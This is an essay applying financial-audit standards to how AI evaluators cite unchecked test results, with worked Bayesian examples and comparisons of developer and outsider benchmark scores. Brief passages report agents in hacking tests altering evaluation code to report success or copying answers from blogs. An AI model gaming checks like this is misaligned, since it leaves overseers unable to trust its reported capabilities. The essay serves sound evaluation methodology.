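The notes to a company's accounts sometimes contain figures marked "unaudited", which the PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017) allows only if the auditor does not need them to form an opinion. For example, a company that bought a rival in October may add a note estimating what the two would have earned together over the whole year. The accounts can be fair without this estimate, so the company may label it unaudited, although the auditor still has to audit the purchase. The PCAOB contrasts this with a company's share of the profits of a business in which it holds a large stake. If the share is material, meaning large enough to matter to readers, and the auditor needs to examine it to form an opinion on the accounts, labelling it unaudited does not remove the need to audit it. An auditor that cannot do this work has a scope limitation.

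Some shops and hospitals hire outside firms to count their stock. In AI 23, the PCAOB says an auditor cannot accept such a firm's report instead of observing a count itself. The auditor has to study the firm's procedures, watch them in use, make or observe some counts and recalculate some of the totals. This is a kind of partial re-performance, since the auditor can ordinarily do less counting than it would have done without the firm. But any restriction on the auditor's judgment about how much contact with the stock it needs is a restriction on the scope of the audit.

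*International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, cited here in the edition from South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, contains the international rules for scope limitations. The auditor first looks for another way to get the evidence. If a fire has destroyed a company's sales records, for example, the auditor may be able to reconstruct the sales from bank statements and customers' records. If that produces enough evidence, there is no scope limitation. If it doesn't, the auditor has to judge how much harm an undetected error could do.

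If the error could be material but not "pervasive", the auditor gives a qualified opinion, vouching for the accounts with a stated exception. If the error could be both material and pervasive, the auditor disclaims an opinion and so gives none. An error is pervasive if it affects many parts of the accounts, affects a few parts that make up a substantial proportion of the whole, or concerns a disclosure that readers need in order to understand the accounts. The same missing document could therefore lead to a qualified opinion at one company and a disclaimer at another.

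The cause of the gap can also matter. If management caused it, for instance by stopping the auditor from writing to the company's bank, the auditor must ask management to remove the obstacle and, if it refuses, take the matter to the board and look for other evidence. If the auditor still can't get enough evidence, the outcome under ISA 705 depends on how serious the possible errors are, and in the worst cases the auditor should preferably withdraw. The PCAOB is stricter and ordinarily expects a disclaimer whenever the client imposes a restriction that significantly limits the audit. I think there is a good case for the stricter rule, because a company that blocks a simple check may be hiding the error it would find, which gives the auditor less reason to trust their own estimate of how bad the error could be.

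An audit can be narrow without having a scope limitation. An auditor asked for an opinion on the balance sheet alone can give a clean one if it has full access to the relevant records and does all the work it considers necessary. The carve-out is similar, because OneTrust's description and Schellman's opinion both state that Microsoft's controls are outside the examination. If OneTrust had refused to show Schellman its own access logs, that would have been a scope limitation, because Schellman could not have finished the work it had agreed to do. In the AICPA's model report for serious cases of this kind, *Illustrative Service Auditor’s Report for a Type 2 Examination*, the auditor disclaims an opinion because of a scope limitation.

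### A worked example

The IAASB's standard ISA 720 includes a model report for a company, ABC, that has bought a stake in a foreign business, XYZ. ABC's auditor asked to see XYZ's financial information and to speak to its management and auditors, and XYZ refused. The IAASB leaves the amounts blank, so suppose ABC's group has net assets of €200 million and a yearly profit of €40 million. ABC values its stake in XYZ at €18 million and includes €3 million of XYZ's profit in its own. The auditor has decided that an error of €2 million would matter to investors.

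The auditor first looks for other evidence, such as published audited accounts for XYZ. In this example, XYZ has published none, and no other evidence is sufficient. The stake could then be worth anything from nothing to more than €18 million, and if XYZ made a loss, ABC's profit could be too high by more than the €3 million it has recorded. Either error could exceed €2 million, so the gap in evidence is material. But it affects only one investment, which makes up 9 percent of net assets, and one source of income, which makes up 7.5 percent of profit. The auditor can reasonably decide that the gap is not pervasive and give a qualified opinion.

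The auditor states in the opinion that the accounts are fair "except for the possible effects" of the matter, and explains the exception in the next section. The PCAOB would reject "except for the above-mentioned limitation on the scope of our audit", because the exception should concern the figures that may be wrong, not the auditor's difficulty in checking them. It also rules out "subject to" because the phrase is not clear or forceful enough. The auditor cannot leave ABC to explain the gap in a note to the accounts, since the auditor is responsible for describing what it did and did not examine.

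ABC's management might offer to mark the XYZ figures "unaudited" in return for a clean opinion. The auditor would have to refuse, because a clean opinion would cover totals that still include those figures.

The gap also affects what the auditor can write about the rest of the annual report. Suppose the chairman claims there that XYZ contributed €3 million in its first year. The auditor has no evidence that this is false, but writing "We have nothing to report" would suggest that it had been able to consider the claim properly. So in the IAASB's model, the auditor writes about this claim that "we are unable to conclude whether or not the other information is materially misstated".

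If ABC valued its stake at €140 million, the possible error would be as much as 70 percent of the group's net assets, and the auditor would disclaim an opinion. ISA 705 would then forbid the auditor to include clean opinions on ABC's cash and buildings in the same report, because they would contradict the disclaimer and might lead a reader to conclude that most of the accounts were sound.

### Do readers notice the difference?

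All of this assumes that readers notice which parts of a document the auditor has vouched for. Hodge tested the assumption in an experiment published in *The Accounting Review* in 2001, when companies were starting to put their accounts on websites with links to unaudited material. Some investors read about a company on web pages that linked audited and unaudited information, and others read on paper. The web readers mistook more of the unaudited information for audited information and considered the unaudited information more credible.

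The investors who found the unaudited information more credible also expected the company to earn more. Confusion about what an auditor has checked may therefore affect what people will pay for shares. But this finding is a correlation, and investors who already liked the company might have been readier to believe what it told them. The comparison of web pages with paper also does not separate confusion caused by the links from confusion caused by reading on a screen.

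Hodge also found that marking the information "AUDITED" or "NOT AUDITED" reduced the effects. This is the best evidence here that labels help, but it does not show that they remove the confusion entirely, or that a disclaimer elsewhere in the document works as well. In the OneTrust report, the auditor's disclaimer is on page 2 and the material it concerns starts on page 62. A reader who starts there will see that management provided the information, but may not realise that the auditor did not test it.

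Later research bears on Hodge's findings only indirectly. *Hyperlinking Audited Financial Statements to Unaudited Information* (Pike and Lanis, 2003) revised his model for websites that carried the logo of WebTrust, a service in which accountants attest to the website. Such a logo could plausibly make matters worse, because readers who see an accountants' seal on a page may think it applies to every number there.

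Durney's *Connecting the Dots* reports an experiment that linked a company's descriptions of its risks to the lines in the accounts that those risks could affect. The links changed retail investors' judgments, but the risk summaries that the US markets regulator had recently begun to require did not. According to the American Accounting Association's summary of the study, a separate test with 92 professional investors found no significant difference between versions with different links. The professionals may already have been making the connections themselves.

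This experiment did not test whether people could tell audited information from unaudited, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Hodge. The researchers wanted readers to connect the two parts of the document, while Hodge worried that they would. But both studies suggest that ordinary investors' judgments depend partly on how a document connects its parts. The result for professionals is limited evidence, because a test with 92 people can miss a modest effect.

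SOC auditors try to prevent misreadings partly by restricting who may use their reports. Schellman restricts its report on OneTrust to customers, business partners, regulators and a few other groups who know enough about controls and subcontractors to understand it, and warns that no one else may rely on it. A developer's system card is public, and an AI evaluator whose report is also public cannot assume that readers know what "not evaluated" means.

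## When may a finding be cited and left out of the conclusion?

A lead auditor may cite a finding it has not checked and leave it out of its conclusion if the conclusion does not depend on the finding and would still hold if the finding were true. Auditors can break this rule by relying on a clean result they claim to have left out, or by leaving out a worrying one they should have investigated.

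GAO's *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019) gives American government auditors guidance that comes close to this. It has a category, "undetermined reliability", for outside data that an auditor can neither accept nor reject, for instance because the auditor has no access to the source or somebody deleted the original files. Before using this label, the auditor has to try other routes, such as contacting the data's owners and users or looking for corroborating evidence. GAO does not accept poor planning as an excuse for using such data. By that standard, an AI evaluator that first asked for a developer's logs two days before publication would have a weak case.

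### Reasons to cite and reasons to exclude

The simplest reason to cite an unchecked finding is completeness. In the cyberattack case, many readers of the lead auditor's report will have already read the result of the developer's novice study in the system card. If the report doesn't mention the study, those readers can't tell whether the auditor missed it, distrusted it or relied on it without saying so.

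The auditor may also need to warn people. If another laboratory reports that the model broke into a copy of a hospital's network, hospitals will want to know before anyone has repeated the test.

A report can cite findings to show that they disagree. In a 2018 report on lead water pipes, GAO gave an industry estimate of 6.1 million lead service lines in the United States and a government estimate that such lines served 6.5 million to 10 million homes. The industry estimate came from an unrepresentative sample of 978 water systems, many of which had guessed. GAO explained the weaknesses of both estimates and concluded that nobody knew the total, a conclusion that did not require either estimate to be right.

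The main reason to leave a finding out of the conclusion is that the auditor does not know how good the test was. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) assessed ten benchmarks for AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). Seven had faults in their tasks, and seven had faults in how they measured success. These faults do not always make a result wrong, but an auditor who has seen only the result cannot tell whether they did. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes current tests as insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

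Two tests can also be wrong for the same reason. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* formally defines sources as independent when each source's report depends on the fact it reports and not on what the other sources report. Two testers whose harnesses both stop the model after twenty commands do not meet that standard, even if they have never spoken to each other.

When language models act as judges, shared errors can make a panel worth far fewer independent judges than it contains. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was worth about 2.18 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the figure for a panel of ten at 3.51, and found that changing the model family, the style of prompt or the training seed did not eliminate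 the shared errors. Two auditors that use language models to grade transcripts may have the same problem.

A lead auditor can also count the same evidence twice. This happens if the other provider calls the model low-risk partly because of the developer's novice study, and the lead auditor counts both the provider's opinion and the study. The lead auditor may not notice unless it traces each claim back to the test behind it.

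### The removal check

In the removal check, the auditor deletes the cited finding from the draft and asks whether the remaining evidence still supports the conclusion. GAO suggests that its auditors decide which data they need to assess in much the same way, by asking whether the evidence for a finding would still be sufficient and appropriate without the data.

Suppose the lead auditor's own tests were forty short exercises in exploiting known software flaws, and the model solved three. The auditor also adopted the other provider's network results after reading the transcripts. In its draft, the auditor concludes that the model offers novices little help with cyberattacks, and cites the developer's study with a disclaimer.

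Once the auditor deletes the study, nothing left in the draft concerns novices, because the exercises and the simulated networks tested only what the model could do alone. The conclusion fails the check. The auditor could run its own novice study or get enough of the developer's data to adopt the result. Otherwise it has to narrow the conclusion to attacks the model carries out alone and tell readers that it has not examined how much the model helps novices. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), which concerns audits of content moderation, makes a similar distinction between "unexamined" and "clean", and recommends that auditors decide what will count as uninformative before they extract the data.

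An auditor that has disclaimed several findings should delete them all at once. If it deletes them one at a time, each may look unnecessary because the others are still there.

Deleting the text is not enough if the finding has already made the auditor more confident. Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering", though not as a criticism, for conclusions that rely on facts the report does not state. An auditor that cuts the developer's study from its draft but stays more confident because of it has done this by accident. One precaution is to ask a colleague who has not seen the study what the remaining evidence supports.

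Even careful authors can find it hard to keep to a disclaimer. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, model how often an AI auditor misses the same faults as the AI system it is auditing. They borrow a finding that nine AI judges are worth about two independent votes, and state that they have not re-examined how it was derived. One of their headline results, that a conventional internal audit would find 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect, rests on other assumptions and would stand without the borrowed figure. But they also estimate that an auditor using a different vendor's model would catch 50.9% of the faults that the first system missed, and that estimate would have no measurement behind it without the borrowed figure, so there they have adopted the figure despite their caveat.

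The removal check only works for findings that support the conclusion. If a laboratory reports that the model coached a beginner through a break-in, the lead auditor could disclaim the report, conclude that the risk is low and still pass the check, because removing evidence against a conclusion never weakens it. When a finding counts against the conclusion, the auditor has to ask whether the conclusion would hold if the finding were true. In this example it would not, so the auditor has to investigate before calling the risk low.

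### Using a finding to plan tests

An auditor can leave a finding out of its conclusion and still use it to decide what to test. For example, a developer's study might show that novices always got stuck at the same stage of an attack, and the auditor could then test whether better prompts would get them past it.

GAO did something similar when it reviewed how a federal agency enforced safety rules for trucking companies. The agency had changed how it counted enforcement actions, so GAO could not establish whether the data were reliable and dropped its planned trend analysis. It then asked the agency to estimate how often it used each type of action, examined how the agency had produced the estimates, and decided they were good enough to show general trends.

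An auditor can also rely on a finding by deciding not to run a test. If the lead auditor skips a novice study because the developer's study found no problems, the auditor's conclusion depends on the developer's study even if the report never mentions it. The removal check should therefore also cover the test plan, including whether the auditor would have tested more if it had never seen the finding.

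### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the lead auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. A sound test detects the capability in 80% of models that have it and gives a false positive for 10% of models that do not.

If 200 of 1,000 such models have the capability, the sound test misses 40 of them and clears 720 of the other 800. That makes 760 clean results, of which 40 are wrong, so a clean result lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 5.3%.

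Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the test was faulty and would have come out clean whatever the model could do. Of the 200 dangerous models, 60 get a faulty test and pass. The other 140 get a sound test, which misses 28 of them. That makes 88 dangerous models with clean results. Of the 800 harmless models, 240 pass a faulty test and 504 pass a sound one, making 744. A model with a clean result therefore has an 88 in 832 chance of being dangerous, or 10.6%. An auditor that calls any risk under 10% low could do so after a test it knew to be sound, but not after one with a 30% chance of being faulty.

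For any chance *f* that the test was faulty, the chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous is:

(0.04 + 0.16*f*) / (0.76 + 0.24*f*)

This figure rises from 5.3% when the test is certainly sound to 20% when it is certainly faulty. An auditor that has no idea how likely a fault is can say only that the figure lies between 5.3% and 20%. *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods* examines the general problem of weighing evidence when the likelihood of each result is uncertain.

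A second clean result helps less if both tests may have the same fault. If each test has a separate 30% chance of being faulty, two clean results lower the chance that the model is dangerous to 5.3%. If a single fault would spoil both tests, they lower it only to 8.6%. Ten clean results from tests that would all share a fault leave it at 12.1%, which is higher than after one clean result. Ten sound tests would probably raise at least one false alarm even on a harmless model, so ten clean results start to suggest that the tests are faulty.

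*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a practical version of this rule for evaluators, which is to treat a 0% pass rate across many trials as a warning that the task or the grading is broken before concluding that the model is incapable. The other provider's result in the cyberattack case, in which the model never got all the way into a network, warrants the same suspicion.

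### What an alarm is worth

The sound test raises an alarm for 160 of the 200 dangerous models and 80 of the 800 harmless ones, so an alarm raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 66.7%. If 30% of the tests are faulty and always come out clean, the alarms fall to 112 from dangerous models and 56 from harmless ones, but the chance is still 66.7% because every alarm comes from a sound test.

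An auditor that leaves out an unchecked clean result goes back to its starting estimate of 20%, which is more cautious than the 10.6% the evidence supports. An auditor that leaves out an unchecked alarm also goes back to 20%, which is well below the 66.7% the evidence supports. It therefore has to do more work rather than set the alarm aside. If there is no time for that before publication, it should report the alarm prominently and not conclude that the risk is low.

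This calculation assumes that faulty tests fail by missing things, and many do. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited failures on five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the failures had been scored wrongly, mostly because the grading rejected acceptable behaviour. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collect cases in which tool errors caused more than half of an agent's failures, and others in which evaluators scored refusals as inability.

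But they also list faults that make a model look more capable than it is. Agents in hacking tests have found the hidden strings in online blogs, and others have altered the evaluation code to report success. Results from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service work, can either overstate or understate what agents can do. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of its airline tasks, according to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which takes the figure from earlier work. On the same tasks, Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities had led evaluators to understate agents' ability to succeed repeatedly by nearly 50%.

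None of this research shows how often a faulty test of dangerous capabilities misses a danger and how often it raises a false alarm. The audit of computer-use benchmarks, for example, looked only at failures. The table shows how the chance of danger, initially 20%, changes with these two rates.

| Quality of the test | After a clean result | After an alarm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Certainly sound | 5.3% | 66.7% |
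| 30% chance of a fault; faulty tests always come out clean | 10.6% | 66.7% |
| 30% chance of a fault; half of faulty tests come out clean and half raise an alarm | 8.5% | 44.7% |
| 30% chance of a fault; faulty tests always raise an alarm | 5.3% | 36.8% |

False alarms weaken the case for believing an alarm, but even in the last row an alarm leaves the chance of danger well above 20%. An alarm is also usually easier to check than a clean result, which offers no single run to examine. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an evaluator looking for a rare event, such as an agent deleting a database, can easily examine each apparent case by hand. The lead auditor can read the transcript of the one run in which the model broke in, and if the model copied the solution from a blog, the auditor may know within an hour.

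A clean result can be stronger evidence than a harmful one. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares a model that responds harmfully to 1% of prompts with one that does so for 0.5%. If 520 prompts produce no harmful responses, the evidence favours the safer model by about 14 to 1. A single harmful response would still favour the safer model, but less strongly, because the worse model should have produced about five. If both rates were ten times lower, no harmful responses would favour the safer model by only 1.3 to 1, and one would favour the worse model by about 1.5 to 1.

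These comparisons are about how often a model causes harm. When the question is whether the model can do something at all, as it mostly is in the cyberattack case, Kaur considers a reproduced harmful output far more informative than any number of clean results.

### Does leaving evidence out make the conclusion less accurate?

It often does. If the 30% chance of a fault is a good estimate, 10.6% is a better answer than 20%.

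An auditor that has seen only a system card is usually guessing at the 30%. If the real chance of a fault were 80%, the answer would be 17.6%, and the clean result would have been worth very little. An auditor that still wants to use the finding can publish a separate best guess and state the chance of a fault it assumed. The finding is then evidence for that guess, and the auditor is responsible for the discount it applied. Readers who disagree can substitute their own number, which they could not do if the auditor had blended the finding into its conclusion.

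Buck notes that if assessors fill gaps with their best guess, a developer that is doing surprisingly badly has an incentive to disclose nothing. But marking developers down for silence can make an assessment seem less credible. AI Lab Watch, a site that rated AI companies on safety, at first rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little about it, and some people at Google DeepMind trusted the ratings less as a result.

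Citing a finding as unvalidated avoids some of this trouble, because "no conclusion" does not count as a bad score. A developer that wants more credit can hand over its data. This will not satisfy a government that has to decide by Friday whether to allow a release. The separate best guess is probably more useful to that government than the formal conclusion.

### Does citing a finding lend it the auditor's credibility?

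It probably does, to some extent, whatever disclaimer the auditor attaches. Even in Hodge's experiment, labels were only shown to reduce readers' confusion.

GAO warns its auditors that naming the source of data does not excuse them from assessing it. It makes an exception for some background information, such as a census figure for the US population that only puts another number in context. But if auditors justify an audit of a regulator by estimating how many dietary supplements Americans take, GAO expects them to be reasonably confident of the estimate, because it helps explain why the audit exists. Similarly, the developer's clean result is no longer just background if the lead auditor mentions it to explain why it did so little testing of its own.

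The objection is a good reason to cite fewer findings. An auditor that cites a clean result may do little except publicize it if few people would otherwise see it and it does not contradict anything. Citing a result from a widely read system card is easier to justify, because readers have already seen the claim and the auditor's disclaimer may make them trust it less. Citing an alarm is easier still to justify, because giving a false alarm too much credibility usually does less harm than hiding a true one.

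Where a report states its doubts about a finding also matters. GAO cited the figure of 6.1 million lead pipes, expressed its doubts in the same paragraph, and said in a heading that the total was unknown. An AI evaluator can do the same, and can keep unvalidated clean results out of its summary, because many readers will read no further.

### What the statement should contain

When GAO's auditors use data of undetermined reliability, they have to describe what they did to assess the data, why they could not reach a verdict, why they are using the data anyway and what the limitations are. GAO also suggests telling readers when other evidence supports the conclusion. For an AI test result, the statement should cover the following:

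- The source, including any interest it has in the result. Of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined, 12 gave some details of the evaluators' expertise but only 3 described their background.
- The date of the test, which may be months before the date of publication.
- The version of the model tested, and whether it is the version released. Staufer and colleagues also want evaluators to state what would make a result obsolete, such as substantial further training.
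- What the auditor checked and what it did not. "We reviewed the logs" is too vague. When two AI judges reviewed failures on the computer-use benchmarks, they detected 14 and 10 grading errors with screenshots but only 8 and 6 without them.
- Why the auditor did not check the rest.
- The effect on the auditor's conclusion, including any question that it leaves unanswered.
- Any evidence the auditor knows of that contradicts the finding.

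Even genuine records can be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that recorded the contents of public web addresses but stopped reading at about 8 megabytes. Nobody had tampered with the records, but 74 ended at exactly that limit and so may have covered only the beginning of the content. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that each important record state whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what the observer excluded. A lead auditor that does not know these things about a finding should say so.

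In the cyberattack case, the lead auditor might write:

In its system card of 3 June 2026, the developer reports that access to the model made no real difference to how well novices performed on hacking exercises. The developer ran this study itself in April 2026, on an earlier checkpoint, and has not told us how that checkpoint differs from the released model. We read the system card but did not see the participants' scores, the grading instructions or the transcripts, and we did not repeat the study. We asked for these records on 10 June, and the developer declined, citing the participants' privacy. We do not know whether the result is correct. We gave it no weight in our conclusion, which concerns only attacks that the model carries out alone, and we did not reduce our own testing because of it. We have reached no conclusion about how much the model helps novices. In our own tests, the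 model repaired two broken attack scripts, which may be hard to reconcile with the developer's result.

If the auditor shortened this to "The developer found no uplift (not independently verified)", readers would not learn that the developer had refused to provide its records, that the auditor had seen evidence suggesting uplift, or that only the developer had tested how much the model helps novices.

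## Do developers' own results hold up when outsiders run the tests?

Outsiders' results are often within a few percentage points of the developers' own. Some scores are much lower, usually because the outsider tested a different version of the model or ran it differently.

In one case, an outside firm's results closely matched OpenAI's on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. OpenAI reported a score of 57.9% in *GPT-6 Astra* when it launched the model of that name on 3 September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests many companies' models, got 56% using Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness. It also used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that works with any company's model, according to a post archived by the newsletter The Code. With that harness, it ran each task three times and got an average of 59.1%.

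The gap between 57.9% and 59.1% is equivalent to less than one task. Over 198 attempts, chance alone gives the average a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so the two results agree as closely as anyone could expect. OpenAI's table also listed 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 52.6% for Claude Opus 5, two models from its rival Anthropic. Artificial Analysis got lower scores for both, 52.0% and 49.0%, so OpenAI had not understated its rival's results.

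Vals AI, another testing firm, ran earlier versions of Terminal-Bench in a harness called Terminus 2. Its *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) lists Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 85.8%. OpenAI had reported 88.8%, according to R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026). The gap was larger for an older model, GPT-5.5, on version 2.0. OpenAI's launch table listed it at 82.7%, according to AI Insight Log's *GPT-5.5 Launches Overnight, Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Key Programming Benchmarks*, but Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) lists it at 73.2%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the two scores were within a point of each other, at 69.4% in the launch table and 68.5% from Vals AI. Terminus 2 evidently does not lower every model's score by the same amount. GPT-5.5 may do best in a harness designed for it, or OpenAI may have worked harder to elicit its own model's abilities.

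The table below adds results from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and AutomationBench, a set of business tasks. OpenAI's launch figures for Astra are the model's best scores across effort settings, which control how much it reasons before answering. Most of these figures have no harness listed beside them.

| Model and benchmark | Developer's result | Outsider's result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---:|
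| GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9%, OpenAI, September 2026 | 59.1%, Artificial Analysis, September 2026, mini-SWE-agent, maximum effort | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3%, OpenAI, September 2026 | 39.9%, Artificial Analysis, September 2026, mini-SWE-agent, maximum effort | +2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, AutomationBench | 41.4%, OpenAI, September 2026 | 41.6%, Artificial Analysis, September 2026, maximum effort | +0.2 |
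| GPT-6 Astra, DeepSWE | 74.1%, OpenAI, September 2026 | 68%, Artificial Analysis, September 2026, Codex | −6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSWE | 72.7%, OpenAI, September 2026 | 72%, Artificial Analysis, September 2026, Codex | −1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8%, OpenAI, by June 2026 | 85.8%, Vals AI, by October 2026, Terminus 2 | −3.0 |
| GPT-5.5, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 82.7%, OpenAI, at the model's launch | 73.2%, Vals AI, by June 2026, Terminus 2 | −9.5 |

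On DeepSWE, OpenAI measured Astra slightly ahead of Sol, while Artificial Analysis measured it four points behind. The difference may be noise, but a company deciding whether to upgrade would get opposite answers from the two results.

These pairs can't show how often developers' results hold up in general, because they all concern OpenAI's models and come from the small minority of results that more than one party has published. They also come from tests on which a developer wants a high score. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a low score is more convenient, so a developer whose coding scores hold up may still have tested hacking ability too weakly.

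A developer may also change its figure before any outsider has tested it. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page. The page listed Astra's hallucination rate on an internal test as 4.2% at first, 2% by 5:20 that afternoon and 4.2% again by the next evening. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few points with the checkpoint, the harness and the run. An auditor that copied the 2% on launch day would have cited a figure that OpenAI dropped a day later, so auditors should save a copy of the page along with the number.

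Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat that hallucination test from the published description. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that the system card does not give the number of test items. Artificial Analysis measured a 51% hallucination rate for Astra, but it used its own test, so the two figures do not contradict each other.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known gap between a developer's score and an outsider's is on FrontierMath, a set of 300 research-level mathematics problems that can take an expert hours or days. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved over 25% of them. Epoch AI, the research institute that created the benchmark, tested the released o3 and published a score of about 10% on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

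BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports several explanations for the lower score. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or an older set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that had tested an early o3, said the released version was "a different model" and ran with less computing power. Wenda Zhou, who worked at OpenAI, said the company had optimised the released version for speed and real-world use.

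The change in problems probably does not explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the set of 290 included all of those 180, and o3 had failed the other 110, it would still have scored 15.5%.

ARC Prize's own results support the explanation that the model had changed. It tested both versions of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the December version scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with far more, while the released version scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. Because ARC Prize ran both tests, generous scoring by OpenAI cannot explain the drop. But the two versions differed in several ways. The December version had much more computing power, and OpenAI said that its training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. The scores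 don't show how much each difference mattered.

Epoch was only partly an outsider. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems, and Epoch later conceded in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not been clear enough about the relationship. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI also has exclusive access to some of the problems. In this case, the connection makes Epoch's result more believable, because Epoch published a figure that embarrassed its funder.

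Both figures may well be right, but an auditor that adopted OpenAI's 25% figure in January 2025 would have relied on a result for a model that customers never received.

### Why the scores differ

The *checkpoint*, or saved version of the model, is the first thing to compare. In 2025, reports claimed that Meta had published scores for Llama 4 from an internal version of the model. Meta denied it, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini. Even models with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can score differently. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share weights, but in Anthropic's harness they scored 88.0% and 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to R&D World. Fable may have refused some tasks that Mythos accepted, or the difference may be due to chance.

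The *harness* can matter far more than that. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize ran Astra on it in September 2026 with two harnesses and reported both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize ran all of these tests, so the 37-point gap is not due to who did the testing.

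The harnesses differ mainly in what information the model retains. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and uses "compaction", which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction.

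OpenAI argues that its settings match the way people really use its models. ARC Prize thinks the two harnesses answer different questions. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model works with the features its developer designed for it. Both positions seem reasonable to me, but the second question matters more for the lead auditor in the cyberattack case, because an attacker will use whichever harness works best.

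Comparing scores from different harnesses can greatly exaggerate progress. OpenAI's launch table listed Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote that Astra had used OpenAI's harness. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage repeated the comparison without mentioning the difference in harnesses.

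OpenAI's 99.9% matches ARC Prize's figure exactly, but OpenAI may have quoted ARC Prize's runs instead of doing its own. Forlini reports that a draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%. ARC Prize got 98.6% in the Provider Adapter at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, the third-highest setting. If OpenAI did quote those runs, an auditor who treated the two reports as independent would count one finding twice.

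Two honest scores can also differ because the testers allowed different numbers of attempts per question. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. An outsider that allowed only one attempt would get a much lower score than a developer that allowed four.

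The auditor cannot calculate the four-attempt score from the single-attempt score alone and needs the results for each task to estimate it. If Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving any given task on each attempt, it would solve 96.2% of tasks within four attempts. It actually solved 68.7%, which means its failures were concentrated in tasks it could rarely or never do.

A larger *computing budget* usually raises scores too. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. An outsider may not be able to buy the setting the developer used. On launch day, OpenAI raised the score it reported for Sol on a new version of ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, from 5.5% to 11.5%. It then told Forlini that the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy, and that it was looking into going back to 5.5%.

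Reporting the best score at any effort setting also inflates the result slightly through luck. Suppose a developer tries six equally good settings, and chance moves each score by about 2 points. The best of the six will be about 2.5 points too high on average, and an outsider who tries one setting will probably get a lower score.

Differences in grading can make matching results look contradictory. OpenAI reports a score of 41.4% for Astra on AutomationBench, while Artificial Analysis reports 68.5% because it gives partial credit for partly completed tasks. Artificial Analysis also reports a stricter score, which counts only tasks where the model met every objective without breaking a rule. On that measure, Astra scores 41.6%. For Fable 5.1, OpenAI reports 31.4% and Artificial Analysis's stricter score is 32.1%. This agreement is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's results hold up, because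 Artificial Analysis used tasks that Zapier, the benchmark's creator, keeps private.

Testers also have to decide how to handle missing answers. When ARC Prize ran the released o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI-1, o3 answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. Counting the missing answers as wrong would cut the score to about 30%. ARC Prize kept both figures off its leaderboard because the tasks o3 answered first tended to be easier.

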